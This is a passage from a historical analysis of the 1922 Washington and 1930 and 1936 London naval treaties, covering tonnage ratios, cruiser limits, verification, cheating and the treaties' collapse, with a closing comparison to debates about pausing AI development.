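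Even during the burst, the ratio would have held for ships under construction as well as for ships in service. At the end of 1933 the United States and Britain would each have had five ships under construction and Japan three. No navy would have gained a temporary lead because its turn to build came first, so the schedule would have avoided the sudden shifts in power behind the commitment problem. The powers never tested the schedule, because in the London treaty of 1930 they agreed not to lay the replacement keels due from 1931 to 1936 (NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

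The fleets would also reach the 5:5:3 ratio only gradually. The ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, and until then each navy could keep a list of named ships. After the exchanges over the *Mutsu*, those lists came to 525,850 tons for the United States, 558,950 for Britain and 301,320 for Japan. Japan would therefore have about 57 percent of the American tonnage and 54 percent of the British until replacement raised both figures to 60. Britain's extra tonnage came mostly from having more and older ships, so it was worth less than it looked.

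### Sixty percent or seventy

Hughes based the ratio on existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. He reasoned that any other basis would invite endless argument, since every country could find grounds for wanting more. But existing strength was also open to dispute, because the ratio depended on how unfinished ships were counted. On the tonnages in his proposal, Japan's completed ships came to a little over 60 percent of America's. If every unfinished ship counted as complete, the figure fell to about 55 percent. If the *Mutsu* alone counted as complete, it rose to about two thirds, which is one reason the ship was so contentious.

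Japan wanted a fleet 70 percent the size of the American one. Its naval planners expected to fight the American fleet in two parts, first the ships in the Pacific and then those from the Atlantic. If the United States had ten ships in two equal halves, a Japanese fleet of seven would outnumber the first half by seven to five, and a fleet of six by only six to five. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of gunfire in which a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, shows why one ship might matter so much. Under this model, seven ships that destroy five would have √(49 − 25), or about 4.9, left to face the second five, which is nearly an even fight. Six ships would have only √(36 − 25), or about 3.3, left and would lose the second battle. Real battles are much messier, and the Americans might not have divided their fleet, but Japan's demand had a military basis as well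 as prestige behind it.

Before the conference, Goldstein and Maurer write, the Japanese navy considered outcomes ranging from the full eight-eight programme to a complete halt. It decided it could accept almost any of them if it got seven ships to America's ten. Like Tirpitz before the war, it cared more about the ratio than about the amount of building, but Japan was willing to accept a naval holiday, which Tirpitz had rejected.

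The two leading Japanese naval officers in Washington disagreed about whether to accept a 60 percent limit. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought that American industry would win any race and that trying to keep up might ruin Japan's economy. He preferred the limit to the ratio Japan would have after several years of unrestricted building. Katō Kanji, his chief naval adviser, thought that because the United States could build so much faster once a war began, Japan needed to be as strong as possible at the start. The minister prevailed, but many officers never accepted his decision.

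The freeze on bases made 60 percent tolerable to Japan. A fleet that crosses the Pacific needs somewhere to refuel and repair, and without strong bases in the Philippines or Guam the United States could not use its full strength near Japan. If the lack of bases reduced the effective American force in the western Pacific by only a seventh, from 10 to about 8.6, Japan's 6 would give it the 70 percent ratio it had asked for. Britain and the United States gave up little in the short run, since neither wanted to spend the money to fortify those islands. Both remained free to build up the bases they needed for a more distant defence, at Singapore and Hawaii. Goldstein and Maurer judge that the exchange left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

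American codebreakers also intercepted and deciphered Tokyo's secret instructions to its delegation, including the lowest ratio it would accept, and American negotiators used this to hold out for 60 percent. Japan could no longer bluff about what it would settle for, which probably made a settlement quicker and certainly made it better for the United States. The telegrams helped the Americans find Japan's minimum, but Tokyo was willing to accept that minimum because of the bases and Katō Tomosaburō's view of what a naval race would bring.

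### Why there were no inspectors

The treaty required each power to tell the others which ships it planned to replace, when it authorised, laid down and completed their replacements, and the new ships' displacement and main dimensions. It gave nobody the right to check this information, probably because the main obligations were easy to observe from outside. A battleship took about three years to build in a yard that thousands of people worked in or passed by, and it was useless until it went to sea. In Britain and the United States, the legislature also had to approve the money.

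A small violation would also have brought little benefit. One secret battleship would have raised Japan from 9 ships to 10 against 15, or 67 percent. To reach even the 70 percent it had sought, Japan would have had to hide at least two. The other navies could expect to notice well before that and begin building ships of their own.

Scrapping was similarly visible, and it was hard to reverse because a government that changed its mind would have to build a new ship. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a government had to remove the guns, ammunition, fire-control equipment and other fittings from each ship to be scrapped, along with either its armour or its main engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it permanently into a target.

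Other rules were much harder to check. Observers could count ships but not weigh them, so a navy might understate a ship's displacement by a few thousand tons. Changes made inside a ship during a refit were hard to see, as was construction on a remote island that foreigners seldom visited. The first major history of the conference, by Harold and Margaret Sprout in 1940, concluded that the powers had relied too much on hope and should have policed compliance. During the early Cold War, sceptics of nuclear arms control cited the naval treaties as evidence that such agreements needed strict enforcement. The criticism is fair for the limits on tonnage and bases, but less so for the central promise not to build capital ships.

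### Whether the terms mattered

Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument Goldstein and Maurer discuss, suggested that the Washington treaty may have been irrelevant. He argued that voters and legislatures would not have paid for a battleship race in the 1920s, so building would have slowed without a treaty. A good deal of evidence supports this view. Lloyd George wanted to reduce spending, Katō Tomosaburō doubted that Japan could afford to compete, and the American programme faced growing opposition at home. If all the governments wanted to stop building, their agreement is weak evidence that a treaty could restrain one that wants to continue.

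But each government's willingness to stop depended on what the others did. Britain had already tried stopping alone, and the United States had kept building. Lloyd George had also sought a naval agreement twice in 1919, first at the Paris peace conference and then through a special mission to Washington, but both attempts failed. By 1921 his government was prepared to build at least eight new ships if it had to.

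President Warren Harding's motives also count against the idea that a halt was coming anyway. He had campaigned for a large navy, and hoped that if the other powers refused a generous offer, Congress would support more building. "If it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it," he told a journalist a month before the conference. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, did not expect Britain or Japan to accept. A refusal might therefore have restored support for the programme that Berkowitz thought was doomed. Harding could have been wrong about Congress, and no one can know how long it would have kept funding the programme.

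The treaty's tonnage limits were even less inevitable than the agreement itself. Most of those involved expected any deal to let the United States finish its 1916 programme. The General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the American navy, had proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 600,000 for Japan, according to a lecture, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. This was the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio at nearly twice the tonnage, and under it the governments could have gone on building for years. Hughes rejected the Board's figures and took advice from Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, and Captain William Pratt, who helped him prepare the plan to stop building at once.

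## Extending the limits to cruisers, 1923 to 1930

### The race below the ceiling

After the Washington treaty of 1922 stopped most battleship building, navies competed by building cruisers, which were fast, medium-sized ships that scouted for a battle fleet, escorted convoys or hunted enemy merchant ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) describes the situation in 1926.

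| | All cruisers, built and building | Their tonnage | 10,000-ton ships building | 10,000-ton ships authorised or projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 380,670 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 6 | 4 |

The 31 large ships in the last two columns would total about 310,000 tons, nearly as much as Japan's whole capital ship allowance. In 1927 TIME counted three more in France and two in Italy. President Calvin Coolidge tried to slow the American programme by leaving three cruisers out of his budget, but Congress restored the money, and some members tried to authorise ten more. By 1930 the United States planned to have 23.

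Before the treaty, cruisers had usually been much smaller. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) gives their normal range as 6,000 to 7,500 tons. The main exception was Britain's *Hawkins* class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, which American officers had admired during the war. Hughes proposed the limit in December 1921 on the advice of the US Navy's General Board, which already wanted ships of this kind. The limit was just above the size of the largest recent cruisers, and a typical design could grow by a third or more before reaching it.

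American officers wanted the full 10,000 tons because they had few bases in the Pacific and needed ships that could steam 10,000 miles. They also wanted 8-inch guns and a speed of 35 knots. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell 100, but crews could load the lighter shell by hand and fire it faster. The General Board found in its studies that both guns had advantages, and Fanning suspects that it chose the 8-inch gun simply for its size. This left little weight for armour, and according to *Treaty Cruiser*, the ships' builders called them "tin clads".

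Other navies had reason to follow, because a cruiser with 6-inch guns was at a disadvantage against one with 8-inch guns. Building smaller ships saved money but did not entitle a navy to more of them, since there was no cap on the total. Limiting the size and guns of each cruiser without capping the total therefore gave each navy a reason to build its cruisers right up to the limits.

### Geneva, 1927

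In February 1927 Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on the smaller classes of ship. France and Italy declined. France feared having to accept equality with Italy again, this time in cruisers and submarines, as Szudarek (2014) explains in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August.

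The Americans proposed to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to the total tonnage of each class. Britain and the United States would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, and each navy could divide its total among ships as it chose. Britain wanted to apply the ratio only to the 10,000-ton type, limit later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, and let each power have as many of these smaller ships as it needed.

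The Admiralty had calculated in advance that it needed 25 cruisers to accompany the battle fleet, five for every three battleships, and 45 to protect trade. At any time about 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling, so the other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. The same method, which allotted trade-protection cruisers according to the shipping each country had at sea, would give the United States 47 cruisers and Japan 21. The Admiralty treated its 45 as an absolute requirement that did not depend on what other countries built.

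Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the chief American naval adviser, eventually offered to discuss a total of up to 400,000 tons for each country, but insisted on the right to 25 ships of 10,000 tons. Those ships would leave the United States 150,000 tons, enough for 20 more cruisers of 7,500 tons. With the same total, Britain could have its 70 cruisers only if they averaged 5,700 tons. If it also matched the 25 large American ships, its other 45 would have to average 3,300 tons, near the bottom of the range for a cruiser.

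Raising the total would not have helped much. Seventy cruisers of 7,500 tons come to 525,000 tons, far more than Congress would pay to match. If Congress had paid, the United States could have used the same tonnage to build 52 large cruisers. British delegates argued that under a single tonnage total everyone would build to the maximum size, and Hall finds some logic in this. But the British remedy, a 6-inch gun limit on future cruisers, would have hurt the United States. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) noted that smaller cruisers were just as useful to a navy with many bases, and that the limit would increase the value of Britain's forty or more large liners, which it could arm in wartime.

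Hall doubts the Admiralty's case for so many cruisers. Submarines, not surface raiders, had nearly starved Britain in the First World War, and destroyers had defeated the submarines. Since 1922 Britain had also begun building fourteen cruisers with 8-inch guns, the type it now wanted to restrict, so the Americans had reason to be suspicious.

Neither government had prepared properly for the talks. Jones left London in 1926 believing that Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, accepted equality in every class of ship. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, learned of the claim to 25 large cruisers from the British ambassador, and the chief American delegate then denied having made it. Churchill, who had once advocated a naval holiday and was now chancellor of the exchequer, was "not over-anxious" about a breakdown of the talks. Szudarek finds that most British ministers preferred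 failure to the American terms. Lord Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government in protest.

### The London treaty of 1930

After Geneva, the governments concluded that technical specialists could not reach agreement by themselves and decided to use them only as advisers (*The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*). President Herbert Hoover and Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, made a "gentleman's agreement" to suspend naval building while the next conference met (TIME's *CONFERENCE*). This prevented either country from hurrying a ship to completion during the talks, as Japan had done with the *Mutsu* in 1921.

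The five Washington powers signed a new treaty in London on 22 April 1930. Its main limits applied only to the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. The text reproduced by NavWeaps sets these maximum tonnages for the end of 1936:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns over 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
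| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The treaty also capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. In February, Papers Past had reported an American proposal with the same American and British limits, which would have allowed Britain 42,000 more tons of small cruisers than the United States to compensate. The treaty set that difference at 48,700 tons.

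Separate totals for heavy and light cruisers removed the problem that had defeated the Geneva conference, but the negotiators still had to decide how many small cruisers a large one was worth. The treaty let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy ones. This figure is a third of 45,500 tons, the amount by which the United States would have fallen short of Britain's total for all cruisers if it had built only 15 heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons and no extra light ones. The Americans could therefore match Britain in both number of heavy cruisers and total cruiser tonnage, or have three more heavy cruisers and 15,500 fewer tons overall. Britain had to abandon its claim to seventy cruisers, because after its 15 heavy ships, another 55 would have averaged less than 3,500 tons.

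A cap on each class's total tonnage also discouraged navies from always building ships of the maximum size, because a larger ship left less tonnage for the others. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* says that navies responded with new and often smaller designs, weighing the size of each ship against the number they could have.

The powers extended the holiday on building capital ships to the end of 1936, though France and Italy could still build the replacements that the Washington treaty had allowed them to begin in 1927 and 1929. The United States agreed to dispose of three old battleships, Britain five and Japan one, with exceptions for use in training. In 1921 Beatty had argued for slow, steady replacement instead of a ten-year holiday, because Britain would have to pay to keep idle yards open while its fleet grew old. Lloyd George overruled him. The extension made his objection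 stronger. It postponed the start of ten American ships, ten British and six Japanese, and the treaty expressly preserved the right to begin them later. If the Washington schedule remained in force, Britain and the United States could each begin eleven battleships in 1937, and Japan seven.

The treaty limited the rate of building smaller ships in several other ways. Navies could normally replace a newer cruiser only after 20 years, a newer destroyer after 16 and a newer submarine after 13. Britain had many ageing cruisers, but beyond the replacements already under construction it could complete no more than 91,000 tons, or thirteen ships of 7,000 tons, by the end of 1936. Japan could begin some replacements early, including up to 5,200 tons of destroyers in each of 1935 and 1936, which probably helped to keep its shipyards in steady work.

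France and Italy accepted limits on the size of submarines and some other rules, but they stayed out of the tonnage limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines because they had not settled their dispute over equality. The treaty left their obligations to a later agreement. Britain could not safely promise to limit its fleet regardless of what France and Italy built, so the negotiators added an **escalator clause**, a rule that lets a party exceed a limit if an outsider's building threatens it. A party that considered its security "materially affected" had only to tell the other two how much it would add, in which class and why. It did not need their consent or have to wait a set period. The other two could then increase the same class in proportion.

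If Britain had added 15,000 tons of destroyers to counter French submarines, the United States could have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550, although France threatened neither. The clause would have preserved the ratio while all three fleets grew. It covered only building by outsiders, and gave no similar right to build more if a party broke the treaty.

### The three late American cruisers

Japan got at least the 70 percent it wanted in light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but not in heavy cruisers. TIME reported that its chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijirō, had gone to London to win 70 percent of the American total. In heavy cruisers, where the American limit was 180,000 tons, that would have been 126,000 tons, or 17,600 more than Japan received, so the dispute was over about two ships.

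Neither side could concede much. The American General Board had wanted 21 heavy cruisers and thought 18 too few. Australia and New Zealand feared that a larger American allotment would also raise Japan's. Senator David Reed, a delegate to the conference, told a Senate committee that both had refused to sign a treaty that gave the United States 21 (Papers Past's *Naval Treaty*).

The negotiators kept both tonnage limits but restricted how soon the United States could reach its own. Under Article 18, it planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935. It could not begin the sixteenth before 1933 or complete it before 1936. For the seventeenth, the years were 1934 and 1937, and for the eighteenth, 1935 and 1938. The table assumes that the United States built as fast as this allowed and that Japan stayed at its limit of 108,400 tons.

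| End of year | US heavy cruisers | US tons | Japan as share of US | Japan's tonnage compared with 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 72% | 3,400 above |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 68% | 3,600 below |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 64% | 10,600 below |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 60% | 17,600 below |

The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, so the last two rows fall after it ended. On its final day the United States was entitled to 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers but could have completed only 160,000. In the early 1930s, while the Americans were still building up to fifteen ships, Japan's ratio would be higher than 72 percent. American delegates could report a ratio of 10 to 6, while Japanese delegates could report that their navy would in practice have about 70 percent for as long as the treaty lasted.

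The United States conceded little. The British navy minister told Parliament, as Papers Past reported, that the American programme fell from 23 heavy cruisers to 15 before 1936, with an option on three more. The delay applied only to those three, and the United States eventually built all eighteen. Japan gave up the further cruisers it had expected to build.

The schedule was also easy to check, because the parties had to notify one another within a month of laying a ship's keel and again within a month of completing it. Article 18 restricted both dates, which prevented the United States from building all three hulls early and leaving them almost finished until 1936. Some risk remained, since the seventeenth ship might be nearly ready when the treaty expired and the eighteenth well advanced.

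The staggered building schedule postponed the question of whether Japan would accept 60 percent in heavy cruisers once the Americans had built up to their limit. The treaty required the powers to meet again in 1935, and nothing agreed in London would prejudice the position any of them took there. Japan had therefore agreed to the lower ratio without yet being outnumbered to that degree, and could reopen the matter before the seventeenth American ship was complete.

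This use of a rate cap differs from the one in Powell's model, where slowing a shift in power makes a peaceful bargain possible. A fall of 12 percentage points in one class of ship was hardly a reason for war. But Japan knew from the timetable, years in advance, when its position would worsen, and the treaty expired just before most of the decline. A Japanese government that objected to 60 percent so had good reason to refuse a renewal on the same terms. The battleship holiday ended on the same day as the treaty, so the conference had to deal with the postponed battleships as well as the cruisers. Japan's delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

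## The collapse of the naval treaties, 1931 to 1939

### Japan gives notice

The disagreement between Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji over the 60 percent ratio outlasted the Washington conference and gradually divided the Japanese navy. Officers of the Treaty Faction, who were strongest in the Navy Ministry, thought that Japan could not afford a race with the Western powers and that the limits were good enough for the time being. The Fleet Faction, whose leading figure was Katō Kanji, wanted to end the limits. He had never accepted the ratio. Costlow (2022) recounts in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that on the day Japan agreed to it, Katō Kanji shouted, in tears, that war with America had begun. The Treaty Faction prevailed through the 1920s with the civilian government's support, but the London treaty of 1930 split the faction. Many of its members who knew Britain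 or the United States firsthand retired in 1933 and 1934.

Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, and EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* notes the international condemnation that followed. An agreement made at Washington alongside the naval treaty had promised respect for China's territory. Japan's navy might now have to keep the United States out of a war over China, which gave it more reason to resent the 60 percent ratio.

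In naval talks in London in late 1934, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the Japanese, British and American navies. Press Association's *Japan to Act* reported that Hirosi Saito, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, offered to discard half of Japan's navy in return. Halving Japan's 315,000 tons of capital ships would have left 157,500 tons. To match that, the United States would have had to scrap 70 percent of its 525,000 tons. Equal fleets would also have left Japan stronger in its own waters, because the United States had a second ocean to guard. American officials therefore argued for "equality of security" instead of equality of armament, in a statement printed in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), Japan also proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers on the grounds that they were offensive weapons, while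 claiming parity in cruisers and smaller ships. That would have removed the ships the United States most needed for a campaign across the Pacific.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but none had agreed, and that it had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". According to Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, Japan began designing the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships any navy ever built, that same year. The two years' notice warned Japan's rivals but also gave Japanese designers time to finish their plans.

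Senior officers in Tokyo sent the news of Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Treaty by wireless to every squadron and base, and it "caused great rejoicings", as the Waikato Times reported in *Washington Treaty* (1934). The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called it disingenuous to present the withdrawal as a step toward disarmament, since the conference already due could have agreed on smaller fleets without Japan leaving the treaty. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, expressed regret but accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

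### Germany's 35 percent

Britain meanwhile made a separate bargain with Germany. The Versailles treaty of 1919 had limited the German navy to six armoured ships, six light cruisers and some smaller vessels, and had banned submarines. By early 1935 Germany was building submarines and a battleship, the *Gneisenau*. In the *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935), dated 18 June, Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. Germany could have up to 45 percent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or as much as 100 percent after giving notice and holding a "friendly discussion", provided that its whole fleet stayed within the 35 percent limit.

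The 35 percent ratio was much better for Britain than the ten-to-sixteen ratio Tirpitz had called acceptable before the war. But 35 percent of Britain's capital ship allowance was 183,750 tons, more than the 175,000 that France had accepted at Washington. The notes also set a ratio without any ceiling or rate cap. If Britain added five battleships of 35,000 tons and scrapped nothing, Germany gained the right to another 61,250 tons. Germany started with so few ships that at first the capacity of its shipyards limited its buildup more than the agreement did. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

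### The second London treaty

When the main conference met, Japan again asked for a common upper limit, and its delegates left in January 1936 after the others refused. The United States, Britain and France then gave up the ratio and the caps on total tonnage, because none would accept a ceiling that did not bind Japan. The treaty they signed on 25 March kept only qualitative limits, a few bans on building, and an exchange of information. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (New Zealand General Assembly, 1936) gives the full text.

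| Class | Limit on each ship | Ban on building before 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns | Most ships under 17,500 tons |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns | None |
| Cruisers | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Any over 8,000 tons or with guns over 6.1 inches |
| Submarines | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns | None |

The ban on larger cruisers was a building holiday of about six years for the class that navies had competed over since 1922. The ban on small capital ships prevented navies from evading the cruiser ban by fitting slightly bigger guns to a heavy cruiser and calling it a battleship. A party that considered another country's cruiser building a threat could end the holiday for itself simply by notifying the other parties and giving its reasons. The others could then end it for themselves too.

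The exchange of information was more original. In the first four months of each year, each party had to send the others its building programme for that year. At least four months before laying a keel, it had to give the ship's displacement, dimensions, speed, engine power and guns. If it changed the design before starting work, the four months began again. No party could begin a ship that was missing from its declared programmes. In an emergency, a party could depart from that year's programme after three months of consultation, but other parties' building within the limits did not count as an emergency. A government that disliked a rival's plans therefore had to wait for its own next annual programme to respond, which slowed the cycle of reactions. Because a battleship took three years or more to build, each party had well over three years to respond once the notice period was included.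 None of this applied to Japan, which was free to build in secret from January 1937.

The 14-inch gun limit was to revert to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted it by 1 April 1937. Britain had proposed the lower limit, largely to save money. The Admiralty expected Japan to refuse and hoped to give its next ships 16-inch guns, but Japan would not announce its refusal before the deadline. According to an article on the history site Navy General Board, Britain had to order the main armament for its 1937 battleships by late 1936. All five ships of the *King George V* class therefore carried 14-inch guns. The United States was working to a later schedule, so it could use the fallback clause to switch its *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns when Japan refused.

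The treaty's escalator clause allowed parties to exceed its size limits if a country outside the treaty authorised or built a ship that did so. A party had to give notice and consult the others, but after three months each could depart from the limits even without agreement. Britain, France and the United States began talks on 31 March 1938 and signed a protocol on 30 June raising the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons. The United States had asked for at least that much, but Britain preferred about 40,000 because its home dockyards could not dock a ship more than 110 feet wide. The United States built the *Iowa* class to the new limit, while Britain laid down two ships of about 40,550 tons in mid-1939.

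The three governments were responding to an estimate of the size of Japan's new battleships. Japanese diplomats had implied ships of 40,000 tons, but British and American officials believed the real figure was at least 43,000. The *Yamato* class was far larger, at more than 69,000 tons by the Navy General Board's figure. American designers also wanted faster ships, so suspicion of Japan was not the only motive. By early 1938 they were sketching some of just over 49,000 tons.

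### Cheating during the treaties and secrecy after them

Japan laid down the *Yamato* in 1937, when no treaty limited the size of its ships, so the ship was not a violation, though critics of the naval treaties often cite it as one. Several navies did break the limits or give false figures while an agreement bound them.

| Ships | Begun | Tons declared or allowed | Actual tons | Excess | Status |
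|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga* (US carriers) | Converted in the 1920s | 33,000 | About 36,000 | 9% | Over the Washington limit |
| Japanese cruisers | 1920s and 1930s | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3,000 more | About 30% at most | False declaration |
| *Littorio* class (Italy) | 1934 | 35,000 | About 41,400 | 18% | Breach of the Washington treaty |
| *Gneisenau* (Germany) | 1935 | 26,000 | About 32,000 | 23% | False declaration |
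| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 1936 | 35,000 | About 41,700 | 19% | False declaration |
| *Yamato* class (Japan) | 1937 | None | About 69,000 | – | No treaty in force for Japan |

No navy bound by the limits managed to hide more than about a third of a ship's weight. Naval Gazing uses this to defend the treaties, arguing that a 12,000-ton cruiser that passes for 10,000 has a real advantage but is still much better to face than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. Navies could easily deny a small excess, but they would have found it hard to explain ships of twice the permitted size.

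Even so, small excesses could add up. If all twelve of Japan's permitted heavy cruisers had been 3,000 tons over, their total would have been 144,400 tons. That would have been 80 percent of the American allowance instead of 60, and more than the 70 percent Japan had failed to win by negotiation. The 80 percent is an upper bound, because 3,000 tons was the largest understatement. The extra tonnage would not have given Japan more ships, and Hoffman finds no sign that it decided any battle. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal mainly to better tactics, training and weapons.

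Other governments had suspicions but did little about them. The treaties required each party to state what it was building, so accusing a party of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law. Navy General Board's article argues that such a charge needed solid evidence, which was unavailable. Inspectors with access to the yards would have helped more with gathering that evidence than with checking the number of ships.

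### What the yards could still build

Beatty had warned in 1921 that a long holiday in battleship building would leave British yards idle. Two large shipbuilders, Armstrong and Beardmore, closed their yards during the holiday. By the time Britain resumed building battleships, its capacity to build them had shrunk.

In January 1936 the Admiralty planned to order ten battleships over five years, in batches of two, three, two, two and one. It later raised the last batch to two, for an average of 2.2 a year. Churchill's enlarged programme before the First World War had called for 25 ships in six years, or 4.2 a year. The comparison exaggerates the decline because the newer ships were larger. But if the Washington schedule had continued, Britain would have been allowed to begin eleven battleships in 1937 alone, a much faster pace than it could have managed.

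Heavy guns and their mountings took longest to make. In 1937 officials considered building an extra battleship around four 15-inch mountings made in 1915–17, which had been in storage since the navy converted two ships to carriers. Armour was also short, and in 1938 the Admiralty ordered some from Czechoslovakia. The *King George V* was begun at the start of 1937 and entered service in December 1940, after nearly four years rather than the three that the Washington treaty had assumed.

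The holiday was only partly to blame. In 1919, before the Washington conference, the British government had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and it renewed that assumption annually. The resulting budget cuts would have hurt the shipyards even without a treaty. But the holiday reduced demand for battleships in particular, and little else used thick armour and 14-inch guns.

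The United States fell behind because it spent little on new ships. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than three vessels a year, and spread their construction over a long period. It cut construction funds in 1931 and approved none for 1932 and 1933. In 1936 the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit of 135,000. Japan had 79,000 of its permitted 81,000 tons and had scrapped an old carrier to stay within the limit. The two navies were therefore close to parity in carrier tonnage, although the treaty allowed the United States a 5:3 advantage.

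Once Congress was willing to pay, American shipbuilding recovered faster than British shipbuilding. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used economic recovery funds to start building some ships, and in 1934 Congress authorised a fleet up to the treaty limits. By 1939, Hoffman reports, the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. In July 1940, after the fall of France, Congress authorised about 1.3 million more tons in a single act, two and a half times the American battleship allowance under the Washington treaty. The United States had left much of its naval allowance unused for a decade, but it still had the steelworks and engineering firms it needed to expand.

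### Whether the pause stored up a jump

A common objection to pausing a technology is that it creates an overhang. If a government stops the technology while the things it depends on keep improving, progress may leap ahead when the pause ends. To inform the debate about pausing AI, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for trends that stopped for outside reasons and then grew unusually fast until they caught up. It concluded that overhang is uncommon. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 and then rose quickly once cars had jet engines, but did not quite return to its old trend.

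After readers of the study suggested the Washington treaty, its author examined figures for total naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. They appeared to show an overhang for the United States between the wars, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. By these figures, American tonnage rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. He then decided the data were too poor to rely on, because they mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and in places seemed wrong by a factor of ten. He also thought tonnage depends mostly on the international situation and hardly on the technology.

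Counting ships by type gives a better test. The United States commissioned only ten new battleships during the war, fewer than the sixteen capital ships Congress had approved in 1916. The large wartime increase was in carriers, with 27 new fleet and light carriers and many small escort carriers. But the treaties had never imposed a holiday on building carriers, and the United States had not used its full allowance. A shortage of money had held back carrier numbers until the war. Britain had the opposite of an overhang, because its ability to build battleships declined during the pause.

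The *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old size limit, is the best evidence that the treaties delayed growth in ship size, which then came all at once. Japan completed no new battleships during the building holiday, then began one far larger than any before it. Yet capital ships had already more than doubled in size between the British *Dreadnought* of 1906 and the *Hood* of 1920, and several navies had designed bigger ones before the Washington treaty stopped them. Without a treaty, battleships might have reached 69,000 tons by 1941 anyway, in smaller steps. The treaties did make the change more abrupt for Japan's rivals, who had seen no ships of intermediate size that could have helped them predict it.

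### Rival verdicts

Costlow argues that the treaties held back governments that should have rearmed. British and American politicians expected further agreements to reduce their fleets, so they were reluctant to pay for ships they might soon have to scrap. He cites Maurer, who called the attempt to preserve the treaties in the changed conditions of the 1930s "a serious strategic blunder". Costlow also argues that arms control usually confirms what governments have already decided to do. This is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if Congress would not have paid for more ships anyway, the treaties did the United States little harm.

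Hoffman takes that view. Congress rejected Woodrow Wilson's naval expansion in 1919 and cut the navy's budget in 1920, before there was any treaty. The best evidence for his case is how little the United States did where the treaties set no limits. It was free to fortify Hawaii but spent almost nothing on doing so. Until 1930 it could also build as many cruisers and destroyers as it liked, but by 1927 it had 155,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with Japan's 214,000, and 12 postwar destroyers, compared with Japan's 72. Costlow's point about expected treaties may explain part of this neglect, but it can't easily explain why the gap was so large in the classes without limits.

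Naval Gazing goes further and suggests that the limits protected the American and British navies by giving them a target to show their governments. The 1934 act fits this argument because it aimed to build up to the treaty limits, but the 1920s count against it, since Congress repeatedly refused the American navy's requests for enough carriers to reach its limit.

The charge that the treaties bound only the law-abiding has some force after 1936, because Britain, France and the United States kept their battleships to 35,000 tons until mid-1938 while Japan was building ships twice that size. The charge is much weaker for the years before 1937. The promise not to build battleships held from November 1921 to the end of 1936, apart from the exceptions the treaties allowed, and Japan kept it too. Japan ended the arrangement openly and with the required notice, after its politics had turned against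 the treaties. The lack of inspectors had little to do with that decision, though it did let Italy and Japan build heavier ships than they admitted.

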